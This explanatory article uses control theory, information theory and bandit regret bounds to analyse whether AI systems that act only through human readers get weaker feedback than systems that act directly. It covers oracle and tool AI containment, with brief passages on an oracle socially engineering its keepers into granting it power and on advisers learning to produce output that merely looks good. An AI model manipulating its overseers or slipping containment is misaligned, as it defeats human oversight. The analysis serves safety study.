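# Feedback and trial and error in AI systems that act only through human readers

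## The argument that advice gives an AI system poorer feedback than direct action

Feedback is information about the results of an action that returns to whoever or whatever chose the action. Trial and error depends on it, as when a cook tastes the soup, adds salt and tastes again. AI systems differ in how much feedback they get, and much of the difference comes from how they act. Some have direct actuation, which means that their outputs change their surroundings without a person carrying them out, for example by moving a robot or by editing files and running tests on them. Others have only an advice channel, which means that they produce text for a human reader, who decides what to do with it and may not report back. A chatbot that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor has an advice channel.

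According to this argument, a system that can only give advice learns about the effects of its words late, rarely and through the reader's own summary, so it has trouble with any strategy that depends on trial and error. People who want a useful assistant will see this as a drawback, while those who worry about what a very capable system might do will see it as a possible protection and want to know how strong it is.

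The argument has no known original source. It combines ideas from control theory, the engineering study of feedback in machines, and from writing on oracles and tool AI, which deals mostly with what a system may do and much less with the feedback it receives.

### Oracles, tools and agents

The Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), used the word oracle for an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong is more concrete in a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*: an oracle is a confined AI with no physical manipulators, and people interact with it only through text messages. The purpose was containment. Armstrong thought that the main remaining danger was social engineering, in which the oracle talks its keepers into giving it power, and several of his precautions restrict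 what goes out, for instance by allowing only the answers yes, no and undetermined. He also considered restricting what goes in. He rated this lower, because a very capable oracle could infer a great deal from the questions themselves. That counts against any claim that an oracle works in the dark, though a question reveals something about the person who asks and the world she lives in, and need not reveal what happened after the last answer. (Armstrong returned to the subject with a co-author: Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, looked for designs that remove the oracle's motive to manipulate its users.)

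The idea of a tool comes from Karnofsky's (2012) *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He thought the organisation had neglected tools, which he considered a safer kind of system. A tool uses a data set D to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, then summarises the calculation for the user. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver takes it, changes the settings or ignores it. Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles because the oracles he had read about had goals of their own that people hoped to restrain, whereas a tool has no such goal. A tool works from a fixed D, perhaps with a few safe ways of collecting more data, and it can print a proposal for gathering more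 where that would help. The results of earlier advice therefore reach a pure tool only if somebody adds them to D.

An agent makes the same calculation and then executes action A. Steve Byrnes gives sending emails and controlling actuators as examples in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, a post he has since marked as old and partly mistaken. When a commenter asked about a voice assistant that can phone a hospital on request, he counted it as an agent. An agent can act directly, but it does not automatically get feedback. Karnofsky's two instructions, read literally, run once and stop, and a program could take one action after another without checking any result. In practice, people build agents that check their results. Another commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that a system with no human in the loop can react faster, as in high-frequency trading. The essayist Gwern has argued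 more broadly, in a passage that appears in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023), that tools will be less capable and less valuable than agents that learn by acting.

### Open and closed loops

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from a textbook on feedback, defines two systems as a closed loop when they influence each other in a cycle, and as an open loop when something breaks the cycle. A thermostat forms a closed loop with the room because it measures the temperature and switches the heating accordingly, while heating on a timer is open loop because it comes on at six however warm the room is.

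Feedback makes a system robust to uncertainty, because a controller that measures the gap between the actual value and the desired one can correct for conditions that its designer did not foresee or that have changed since. The timer takes no measurements, so it works well only as long as somebody predicted the weather. But feedback can also make a system unstable and carry noise from the sensors into its behaviour. In an advice channel, the reader acts as the sensor. If she wrongly reports that a change made matters worse, an assistant that corrects itself on her word will move away from a good answer.

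For systems built on language models, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, express the distinction through the information on which each action depends. Write *o*₀ for what the system observes at the start, *a*ₜ for its action at step *t*, and *h*ₜ for the history up to that step, which includes every observation, action and reward so far. The policy π gives the probability of each possible action in the light of what stands after the bar:

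- open loop: π(*a*ₜ | *o*₀)
- closed loop: π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

A policy π(*a*ₜ | *o*₀) chooses every action from the initial observation alone, so later events cannot alter its plan. Li and colleagues give the example of TaskBench, which requires a model to lay out a whole structure of tool calls from the user's instruction, without feedback from running any of the tools. If the policy instead uses the history so far, π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ), an error message at step three can change step four.

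An advice channel becomes a closed loop when a reader reports a result and the system revises its advice. It stays open only when nobody reports back, as when a user reads an answer and never returns. The argument against advice is that even when readers report back, their reports arrive slowly and contain little information.

### One web server, two channels

Suppose a company's web server responds slowly and an assistant has to find a configuration that works. The server has a few dozen settings, such as the number of worker processes, the memory for the cache and the limit on simultaneous database connections. The settings affect one another, and the right values depend on hardware and traffic that the assistant has not encountered before.

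With direct actuation, the assistant raises the number of workers, restarts the server, sends it some test traffic and reads the log. Response times have hardly changed, but the log now shows requests waiting for a database connection. The assistant raises the connection limit and tests again. Pages load faster for a minute, and then the server runs out of memory, which the log also records. The assistant shrinks the cache and tests again. Each cycle of acting, observing the result and revising is one round, which here contains a single trial but could contain many in parallel. At two minutes a round, the assistant completes 30 rounds in an hour and up to 720 in a day if it runs continuously.

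Suppose the same assistant can reach the server only through a busy engineer who tries one suggestion a day. On Monday it suggests more workers. The engineer edits the file, opens a few pages and writes back "still slow". On Tuesday the assistant must make its next suggestion without seeing the lines about waiting requests. It can't tell whether the extra workers helped a little, did nothing or made things worse, or whether the engineer remembered to restart the server. It might suggest still more workers or turn to the database, but either would be close to a guess. At one round a day, the 720 rounds that fit into a single day of direct action would take almost two years.

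The two cases also differ in their read-back, the part of an action's result that returns to the system. The system gets back the log and the measured response times when it acts directly, but only two words when it acts through the engineer.

These numbers are illustrative, and others would be as realistic. An engineer who spends an afternoon with the assistant, pasting in the log each time, might manage ten rounds an hour. If the server slows down only under Monday morning's traffic, a system that acts directly also has to wait for Monday, so relying on a reader adds little delay. But direct action often does bring fast feedback. Li and colleagues describe Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that sets models long tasks in real terminal environments, where they operate self-contained software systems and refine their actions based on the results of earlier commands.

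### The premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. In unfamiliar conditions, many strategies succeed only after several attempts, each correcting the one before.
2. Correcting an attempt takes a result: the system must learn what the attempt did, in enough detail to choose the next.
3. The advice channel makes results sparse, delayed and filtered.
4. Therefore the advice channel limits strategies that depend on trial and error.

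Control theory helps the argument most at premise 1, because the case for closed loops is that they cope with conditions nobody foresaw. Karnofsky appeals to the same intuition when he writes that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". However, he was objecting to people who might launch an all-powerful AI on the strength of an untested theory, so the missing feedback is the developers', and he was not describing a weakness of tools. His remark still applies as a general observation about plans, though no measurement supports the word "usually". The word "many" in the premise is just as loose. An assistant needs no trial and error to tell an engineer which setting controls the number of workers, or to help with a server fault it has seen a thousand times.

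Delay bears on premise 1, because attempts that build on one another must happen in sequence. A strategy that needs fifty corrections takes about seven weeks at one a day, however detailed each report is. Sparse results bear on premise 2. If the engineer applies three suggestions and mentions the effect of only one, the assistant learns nothing from the other two. Filtering also bears on premise 2. In that case the report arrives but lacks the detail the assistant needs to choose its next move, as when the engineer says only "still slow".

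These defects can occur separately. An engineer who pastes in the complete log every evening delays the results without filtering them, while one who answers "still slow" within a minute filters them with little delay. Premise 3 therefore combines several empirical claims about how readers behave, any of which can be false of a particular reader. The conclusion should be stated as a limit on a strategy, because a diligent reader can remove most of the obstacle and a hurried one can make it nearly complete.

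It also matters whose trial and error the conclusion is about. The engineer can see the log. If she treats the assistant's suggestion as a starting point and experiments on her own, the server is tuned in a closed loop in which she chooses the actions, much as Karnofsky's driver dislikes a route and asks for another. The server may well end up fast, but the assistant does not control the search. That is what matters for the safety question, since a person judged every step.

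### Which feedback the argument concerns

An AI system that gives advice gets two kinds of feedback, at very different rates. Outcome feedback is information about what happened in the world after somebody followed the advice, such as whether the server is still slow or the patient recovered. Reader feedback is information about how the reader responded to the text, through replies, ratings or continued use. A single message can contain both, but if the engineer writes "thanks, very clear" before she has touched the server, the assistant has only reader feedback.

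The argument applies mainly to feedback about outcomes. Feedback from the reader in a chat can arrive within seconds, with every reply. When the aim is to change the reader's opinion or her willingness to do something, the two kinds of feedback are nearly the same, because her reply is already evidence of the outcome. The social engineering that Armstrong feared from an oracle is an example, so the argument is least reassuring about the danger that worried him most.

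Reader feedback can also mislead about outcomes. In a passage that appears in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton contrast rewards from an agent's experience of its environment with rewards from human prejudgement. A person prejudges a configuration when she reads it and rates it without running it. Her rating reflects how good the configuration looks to her, so an assistant that learns from such ratings gets better at producing configurations that look good.

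Silver and Sutton were concerned with learning, so it matters when feedback arrives. Feedback during use enters the conversation and affects the next suggestion, but does not change the system's parameters. Feedback during training changes the parameters and so affects every later conversation. Li and colleagues describe conventional training on fixed data sets as an open loop, in which the training procedure measures how far the model's answer is from a reference answer, but the consequences of that answer never reach the model. Training in an interactive environment closes that loop.

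Training and use can be open or closed independently of each other. Developers could train a model on text alone and then give it a terminal, so that it first gets results in use. They could also let a model practise on thousands of simulated servers and then release it purely as an adviser. The argument in its plain form is about use, and it is weaker for the practised adviser. That adviser still gets one round a day and two words of read-back through the engineer, but few servers would be unfamiliar to it, and premise 1 applies only to unfamiliar servers.

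## How much information a reader's report returns

When the engineer writes "still slow", the assistant learns less than it would from the server's log. Information theory provides a measure of the difference, and two results from control theory relate it to how well any controller, human or machine, could steer a system using such reports. Experiments with language models give some idea of how much the missing detail affects results in practice.

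### Entropy and mutual information

Suppose the slow server has one of eight faults, and the assistant has no reason to think any of them likelier than the others. Three yes-or-no questions will identify the fault if each one halves the remaining candidates, from eight to four, to two, to one. The uncertainty about the fault, which information theorists call its entropy, is therefore 3 bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. In general, if *X* is the state of a system and *p*(*x*) is the probability that it has the value *x*, the entropy is

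*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

where the sum runs over all possible values. Lopsided probabilities lower it. If one fault accounts for nine slow servers in ten and the other seven share the remaining tenth equally, the entropy falls from 3 bits to 0.75. An assistant that knows which faults are common has less left to find out before anybody reports anything.

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) puts it. For a system in state *X* and a controller that takes action *C*,

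*I*(*X*;*C*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*C*)

where *H*(*X*|*C*) is the average uncertainty about the state that remains for somebody who knows which action the controller chose. If the engineer names the fault and the assistant picks the matching fix, the mutual information is 3 bits. If she narrows the fault down to four candidates and the assistant acts on that, it is 1 bit. "Still slow" rules out only the fault that the last suggestion would have cured. Seven candidates remain, with an entropy of 2.81 bits.

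### What feedback can add to blind action

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, used these two quantities to set a limit on feedback. They treat control as the removal of entropy. The system starts in an uncertain state *X*, the controller acts, and the system ends in a state *X*′ that ought to be less uncertain. The entropy removed is Δ*H* = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*′), and they proved that

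Δ*H*(closed loop) ≤ max Δ*H*(open loop) + *I*(*X*;*C*)

The first term on the right is the most entropy that an open-loop controller, whose action has no mutual information with the state, could remove. A closed-loop controller can therefore remove at most one more bit of entropy for each bit it gathers about the system.

A dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and turns all the way round, so one notch past 7 is 0. It is equally likely to start at any position, and the controller must bring it to 0 by turning it some number of notches. A blind controller might turn it by three. Each starting position then leads to a different final position, so all eight remain equally likely and the controller has removed 0 bits of uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd also proved that no random mixture of blind actions beats the best single one, so picking the number of notches at random would not help.

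Now let somebody report whether the dial is in the upper half (4 to 7) or the lower half (0 to 3). The controller turns the dial back four notches on "upper" and leaves it alone on "lower". Either way the dial ends somewhere between 0 and 3, with an entropy of 2 bits, so one bit of report has removed one bit of uncertainty. If the report gives the exact position, the controller turns the dial back by that number, always reaches 0 and removes all 3 bits. (Touchette and Lloyd's own example is the smallest case, a single binary digit that the controller can flip or leave alone. Blind, the controller removes nothing, and if it knows the digit it removes all the uncertainty.)

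Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explain the limit by noting that a closed-loop controller that has received a report is in the same position as an open-loop one that starts from a narrower range of states. After the report "upper", four positions remain and the controller has to choose one turn that suits all four, so the turn itself can do no more than a blind turn could.

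A controller can easily fall short of this limit. Suppose it responds to "upper" by turning the dial two notches forward. Positions 4 to 7 move to 6, 7, 0 and 1, which makes 0 and 1 twice as likely as 2, 3, 6 or 7. The entropy is then 2.5 bits, so the one-bit report has reduced it by only half a bit.

Some actions need no report at all. If the dial has a spring and a release button that returns it to 0 from any position, a blind controller can press the button and remove all 3 bits of uncertainty about the position, leaving none for feedback to remove. Touchette and Lloyd call such actions dissipative. They send many starting states to the same end state, whereas a turn of the dial sends each state to a different one. Their 2004 paper gives the hand brake as an example of a device that works without information about the state. The equivalent for a server is restoring it from a copy known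 to work. An assistant that recommends this may fix any of the eight faults with one message and no reply. The limit therefore restricts an adviser only to the extent that resets and other catch-all remedies are unavailable, too expensive or unsuited to the goal.

Even where feedback is necessary, a short report can add more control than its length suggests. In the 2004 version of the theorem, the open-loop term is the most entropy that blind action could remove from *any* starting distribution, and blind action may remove much less from the system's actual one. Suppose four of the eight faults are in the database and four are in memory, and the company has a repair script for each half. Each script makes the server healthy if the fault is in its own half and otherwise changes nothing. If the assistant recommends a script blind, the server ends up healthy half the time and has one of four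 faults the other half. That leaves 2 bits of entropy, so the script has removed 1 bit. If the engineer first writes "database" or "memory", the assistant recommends the right script every time, which removes all 3 bits. The one-bit report has added 2 bits of control. The theorem still holds, because the database script alone would remove 2 bits from a server that certainly had a database fault. This matters for safety because one word may be enough to select among a few powerful, specialised actions, and a reader who has such actions available is less protected by the brevity of her reports.

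Low entropy also does not guarantee success, since a server that has crashed for good is in a very predictable state. Touchette and Lloyd accept that control requires more than limiting entropy, but they regard the ability to limit it as a prerequisite. Their inequality covers only a single action, and a controller that acts thirty times can gather new information before each one.

### The question that the report answers

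Suppose the server has twenty on-off settings and exactly one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible configurations works. Twenty yes-or-no answers will identify it if each answer halves the remaining options, for example if the engineer can find out separately whether each setting should be on.

Compare an assistant that proposes one complete configuration and asks "did this one work?". If the chance of a yes is *q*, the answer carries on average

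−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*)

bits. With *q* at one in a million, that is about 0.00002 bits. The answer is nearly always no, and each no eliminates one configuration out of a million. A yes would be worth 20 bits, but the assistant would need about half a million attempts on average to get one, and at one attempt a day that takes well over a thousand years.

The limit comes from what the engineer can see, not from the trial itself. If she could see how many of the twenty settings were right, but not which ones, the trial would return about 3.2 bits on average. If she could see which ones were right, it would return all 20 bits, and the assistant would only need to flip the wrong ones.

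A bare yes or no gives more information to an adviser who already knows a lot. When a suggestion has an even chance of working, the reader's "worked" or "didn't work" carries one bit on average. At one chance in ten it carries 0.47 bits, and at one in a hundred 0.08. Prior knowledge therefore improves the adviser's first suggestion and also makes a terse reply to it more informative.

An assistant that expects short replies has reason to design its suggestions as experiments. Programmers do this when a program has broken after a thousand small changes. They undo half the changes, see whether the fault is gone, and repeat with the half that contains it, which takes ten trials. The method needs a fault with one cause and a way to test each half separately. If the twenty settings work only in a single combination, and every other combination fails in the same way, the halves can't be tested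 separately. The suggestion that halves the possibilities is also often not the one most likely to fix the server today, and an engineer with users waiting may refuse to use her one trial on it.

### What readers omit, summarise and misattribute

So far we have assumed that the reader correctly answers every question the assistant asks. Real readers sometimes forget to answer, shorten the result or attribute it to the wrong cause, and each of these reduces the number of bits the assistant receives.

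A reader who reports every day which half the dial is in returns 1 bit a day. If she reports on only one day in three, and her silences are unrelated to the dial, the average falls to a third of a bit. Silence is seldom unrelated to the outcome, though. An engineer who writes only when a suggestion has failed returns as much information as one who always writes, provided the assistant knows her habit, because silence then means success. The loss is greatest when silence has several possible explanations. The engineer may have solved the problem and moved on, never tried the suggestion, or given up on the assistant, and these call for quite different next steps.

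A summary keeps some distinctions and discards others, and its length is a poor guide to its usefulness. "Still slow" and "it's the database" are about equally short, but only the second is enough to identify the right script. The engineer has to know, or guess, which distinctions the next suggestion will depend on. The assistant can help by asking for them, for example by asking how many requests are waiting for a connection. It may infer more from a summary than the engineer realised she had included, but it cannot recover a distinction that the summary left out, because reasoning about a message adds no information about the thing it describes.

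Misattribution can do more damage than either. Suppose the engineer restarts the server while applying a suggestion, the restart fixes the fault, and she credits the suggestion. In the dial example, a reporter who names the correct half nine times in ten supplies 0.53 bits instead of 1. One who is right three times in four supplies 0.19 bits, about a fifth of the full amount, and one who is right half the time supplies none. A controller that follows the nine-in-ten reporter will also leave the dial in the wrong half one time in ten, with no sign of the error. Asking again helps if her errors are independent of one another, but not if she believes that restarts never matter, because she'll make the same mistake each time.

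These reporters are hypothetical, and the figures are calculated, not measured. Only data from actual users of AI systems can show how often they omit, shorten or misattribute results, and the rate surely varies with the user, the task and the effort that a report takes.

### Systems that drift between reports

Unlike the dial, which stays where it is until somebody turns it, many systems change on their own, and a controller needs a minimum flow of information just to keep uncertainty about them from growing. Touchette and Lloyd give the example of a chaotic system in which every available action still spreads nearby states apart, so the open-loop term is negative. If uncertainty grows by at least λ bits per step whichever action the controller takes, the controller has to gather at least λ bits per step to offset that growth.

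For linear systems, the corresponding result is the data-rate theorem. In a linear system the next state is a fixed combination of the present state and the control input, *x*ₜ₊₁ = *Ax*ₜ + *Bu*ₜ, and the eigenvalues λᵢ of the matrix *A* act as growth factors. A disturbance with a factor of 2 doubles at each step, and one with a factor of 0.5 halves. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) gives the standard form of the condition for stabilising the system:

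*R* > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|, summed over the factors with |λᵢ| > 1

Here *R* is the feedback rate in bits per step. Disturbances that die away on their own add nothing to the sum. Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter (2015), in *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information*, note that several earlier papers used different definitions of the data rate but found the same critical value, which depends only on the unstable part of the uncontrolled system.

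Suppose a disturbance doubles every hour, and the controller knows its size to within some range. An hour later that range is twice as wide, and one well-chosen yes-or-no answer halves it again. The controller therefore needs more than 1 bit an hour, or more than 24 bits a day. A second disturbance that grows by half every hour would add log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits an hour, and bring the total to about 38 bits a day. A disturbance that doubles once a month requires just over one bit a month, which even a very terse reader could supply.

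Twenty-four bits fit in a single eight-digit number. But if the engineer reports once a day, that number must give the size of the disturbance to within one part in 2²⁴ (about 17 million), because any error grows by that factor before she writes again. No dashboard is that precise, and a new disturbance that begins an hour after her message has 23 hours to grow before the next one. So a daily report of any length fails in practice against something that doubles hourly. For a badly configured server that stays equally slow from one day to the next, the sum is zero and the theorem sets no minimum.

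The classical theorem assumes that somebody measures the state perfectly and encodes the measurement efficiently. An engineer who glances at a dashboard does neither. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to her case. Li, Liu and colleagues take the observation process as given, including its noise and distortion, and ask whether the observations carry enough information to control the system. Their measure, directed information, counts only what each observation adds to the earlier ones, and they apply it to the unstable part of the system. They prove that its rate must be at least the same sum of logarithms, whether or not new disturbances keep arriving. By this measure, a long report about components that settle by themselves adds no information, and neither does a third "still slow" that was predictable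 from the first two.

Reaching that rate may still not be enough. Li, Liu and their co-authors can guarantee control only above a higher threshold, which adds a term for how far the remaining uncertainty departs from a bell curve. (For some kinds of observation this term is zero.)

Most things people ask for advice about are not linear systems. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) notes that holding a nonlinear system at a point, within a region or from any starting state are fundamentally different problems, but similar methods handle all three in linear systems. *Action-Directed Information*, which studies a simulated walking machine, uses the theorem as motivation and warns that the same kind of formula is not automatically a threshold in that setting. For a rumour, a market or an epidemic, the figure of 24 bits a day is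 at best a rough indication of how demanding an hourly doubling would be.

### Experiments that vary the read-back

These limits apply to an ideal controller. Experimenters can measure how much feedback helps an actual language model by holding the model fixed and changing only what it gets back. The tests below all measure capability at benign tasks, such as writing scripts or steering a simulated car, and software returns the results directly to the model. They give no direct evidence about harmful strategies or about feedback that passes through a person.

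The largest of them comes from chip design, where engineers write short scripts to make electronic design automation (EDA) programs work together. In *Run, Read Back, Refine*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes such scripts and tested it on 449 tasks across three scripting languages and four commercial programs. A task counts as solved if the script runs without error and the resulting design passes every check. The agent used DeepSeek-V4-Pro throughout and attempted all 449 tasks five times in each configuration.

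| What the agent had | Tasks solved | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documentation nor execution | 19.7% | 3.6 |
| Documentation search, no execution | 68.6% | 16.9 |
| Documentation and execution, nothing returned | 68.8% | 16.6 |
| Documentation and execution, pass or fail returned | 71.9% | 43.2 |
| Documentation and execution, full result returned | 76.5% | 25.6 |
| Execution with full result, no documentation | 66.2% | 26.3 |

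The full result consists of the script's printed output, any error trace, the outcome of each check and the state of the design. Searching documentation in advance raised the success rate by 49 points. Read-back then added 8 points, 3 from a bare pass or fail and almost 5 from the rest of the detail. On tasks like these, an adviser with good reference material but no reports would therefore keep most of its ability.

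Two details of the set-up complicate that reading. The agent with documentation search also had notes from earlier offline sessions, in which another agent had tried out the software's functions and recorded how they behaved, so some of the "offline" knowledge was old feedback in written form. More importantly, an agent without documentation that could run scripts and see the full result solved 66.2% (last row of the table), nearly as many as the agent with documentation and no execution. It often used its runs to query the software about its functions, so execution partly replaced the missing manual. Read-back looks like the smaller contribution partly because documentation was added first. If nobody has written a manual for the reader's situation, an adviser without read-back is close to the 19.7% row.

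With only a pass or fail, the agent also made more tool calls, 43.2 per task against 25.6 with the full result, and it still solved fewer tasks. Liu and colleagues explain that without usable error information the agent guesses at what to try next. A wasted call takes software seconds, but an AI adviser would have to ask a person to carry out each extra trial, and she might stop answering long before 43 requests.

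Differences between the languages support the same conclusion. The 157 tasks in the scripting language SKILL repeat the functions of tasks in another, PyAether, so the two sets should be about equally hard. The agent solved 82.5% in PyAether and 59.1% in SKILL. When a script failed, 88.6% of the non-empty error logs in PyAether included a line number, compared with 0.2% in SKILL, where the log is typically one line with the name of a function. In the SKILL attempts that ran out of time, the agent had run its code a median of 23 times, compared with 4 in successful attempts, and it kept rewriting whole scripts instead of repairing the faulty part. Most of those timeouts were on tasks that the agent solved in another of its five runs, so the tasks were not too hard for it.

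Liu and colleagues treat the difference between no read-back and pass or fail as a secondary result, and its 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 5.8 points. They work for Changxin Memory Technologies, the chip maker that has put the system into production. The tasks come from vendor documentation that they can't redistribute, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. The choice of model also made a larger difference than going from no read-back to full results. When given full results, the six models they compared solved between 53.2% and 76.5% of the tasks.

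In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had language models design vehicles and catapults in a physics simulator based on the game *Besiege*. A description of what had happened, such as the boulder's path or a list of broken parts, helped the models more than a bare score, which ranks designs but often does not reveal which joint or support failed. The human beginners they watched switched between small fixes and complete redesigns, while the models tended to keep editing their first idea, which limits how much a detailed report can help them.

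The other study, *Iterative Policy Structure Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), varied the form of the feedback that GPT-5-mini received while revising a program that drives a simulated racing car. The model made four revisions. When it received no results from the track, the car's score collapsed. When it received the complete table of measurements from each drive, the score fell to 415.4 at the second revision but eventually reached a high level. When the model instead wrote its own tests, software ran them on the table and the model received only the answers. One answer showed that the car steered back towards the centre in only 14.9% of the steps it spent off the track, and the model strengthened that part of the program. In this condition the score stayed above 839 throughout, and the model read about a quarter as much text. This was a single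 simple task, but it suggests that a summary can be better than the full record if it answers questions the model has chosen. An engineer who looks up the three numbers that an assistant asks for produces this kind of summary.

There is also evidence that feedback can hurt performance. *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making* (Yang, Leitner and Burke, 2025) tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on moving a marker through a grid to a goal, adding one kind of feedback after another to the prompt. On a 5×5 grid, Llama reached the goal in 98% of episodes with the task description alone and in 33% with everything added, below the 44% achieved by random moves. Little of that drop came from the grid's feedback. Llama still succeeded in 95% of episodes with the effects of its past moves and its rewards in the prompt, and most of the drop came when the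 prompt also included the model's own summary of its strategy. On a 16×16 grid, however, adding only feedback about the effects of its moves cut its success from 94% to 64%.

Qwen's results were more erratic. On the small grid, the same feedback about its moves lowered its result from 92% to 0%, and adding the rewards raised it back to 63%. Yang and colleagues suggest that extra feedback draws the model's attention away from what matters. Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much more capable model, gained from each increase in read-back, so extra feedback may mainly hurt weak models or those given clumsy prompts. An engineer who pastes in the whole log gives the assistant more information, but whether the next suggestion improves depends on how well the model can use it.

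## Delay and the number of rounds

A detailed report also has to arrive in time for the next decision. An assistant that gets the full log a week late has already made several more suggestions without it, and one that gets only four reports can revise its advice only four times. Researchers have calculated how much such delays and limits worsen results in the multi-armed bandit, a simple model of trial and error.

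### Bandits and regret

A gambler faces a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that pay out at different rates. She doesn't know the rates, and she can only find the best machine by spending turns on the others. Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, give a medical version, in which the options are treatments and a trial succeeds if it cures the patient. An assistant with a list of candidate server configurations faces the same kind of choice. (Bandit papers call a single trial a round, and their word for a round in the sense used so far is a batch.)

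Regret measures how much a learner loses by not knowing the best option from the start. If there are *K* options and *T* trials, μ* is the success rate of the best option and μₜ is the rate of the option chosen at trial *t*, then

regret = *T*μ* − Σ μₜ

where the sum runs over all *T* trials. Suppose one configuration works 60% of the time and another 50%. Over a million trials, a learner that always picks the better one expects 600,000 successes. A learner that alternates between them expects 550,000, so its regret is 50,000. A learner that sees each result at once can keep its regret to the order of √(*KT*), here about 1,400, whatever the two rates are. (This figure, like the others below, leaves out constant factors.)

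That holds when each option's success rate stays fixed. Theorists also study an adversarial setting, in which the results can change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, as if an opponent had chosen them. Regret then compares the learner with the single option that would have done best over the whole run.

### Results that arrive late

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that when a learner keeps choosing while it waits for results, the delay adds to regret if the odds are fixed and multiplies it in adversarial problems.

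With fixed odds, a late result is as informative as a fresh one, because the success rate it measures hasn't changed. If results arrive 100 choices late, the learner makes its first 100 choices without any feedback. If the options' success rates average 0.1 below the best one's, the learner loses about 10 successes on those choices, whether it continues for a thousand trials or a million. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this kind. The term that delay adds to the bound depends on the largest number of results outstanding at any one time and doesn't grow with the number of rounds, *T*.

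In the adversarial setting, a late result may describe conditions that no longer hold. Joulani and colleagues handle a delay of 99 trials by rotating through 100 copies of an ordinary algorithm. Each copy has the result of its last choice before its next turn, but it learns from only a hundredth of the trials. If the algorithm's regret without delay is √*n* after *n* trials, then over 10,000 trials each copy has a regret of 10, for a total of 1,000, compared with 100 for a single undelayed algorithm.

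An algorithm that pools its results can do better. György and Joulani (2020), in *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits*, achieved a regret of order

√((*TK* + *D*) log *K*)

where *D* is the cumulative delay, the sum of the delays of all *T* results. If every result is *d* trials late, *D* = *dT*. With 10 options, 10,000 trials and a delay of 100, *TK* is 100,000 and *D* is 1,000,000, so most of the regret comes from the delay. The formula gives about 1,600, compared with 480 without any delay. An earlier bound that György and Joulani cite multiplies the delay by the number of options and gives 4,800. Some penalty of about √*D* is unavoidable, since Schlisselberg and colleagues list a lower bound of order √(*TK*) + √*D*. In *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Levy (2025) obtained the same square root of *D* for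 problems in which the best option varies from case to case.

A single late report can make *D* as large as *T*. This happens if the reader mentions the first suggestion only at the very end and reports on all the others immediately. György and Joulani therefore let the algorithm ignore such trials. Each ignored trial adds at most one unit of regret, and only the delays of the remaining results count, so a few suggestions that the reader never mentions again do little harm.

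The small penalty for fixed odds also may not apply to every problem. If the options form a continuum, such as every possible cache size, and similar options give similar results, the guarantee in *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (2026) includes a penalty of order √(*D* log *D*), or about 3,700 for a *D* of one million. This guarantee is an upper limit, so a better algorithm might lose less. In *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026), each option's value is a weighted sum of its features, and the penalty is at most of the order of the longest average delay, which is 100 in the example.

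All these formulas measure delay in trials, not days. An engineer who tries one suggestion a day and reports the result before the next one causes no delay in this sense, even though thirty trials take a month. Her assistant's problem is that it gets few trials. A service with 10,000 users a day and a one-day wait for results has a delay of 10,000 trials, but if the odds of success are fixed, the delay adds only the loss from about one day of choices made without feedback.

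### A few large rounds

Clinical trials put many patients into each round. Doctors treat a group at the same time and use the results to design the next trial, because waiting for each patient's outcome before treating the next would take too long. How much does this cost compared with learning from every patient in turn? Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, answered the question for two treatments, and Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the answer to any number. With *M* rounds, the best strategy has a worst-case regret, also called minimax regret, of order

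*T*^(1/(2 − 2^(1−*M*)))

if we leave out *K* and logarithms. For a million trials this gives:

| Rounds | Exponent of *T* | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | about 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | about 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | about 1,250 |
| One per trial | 1/2 | 1,000 |

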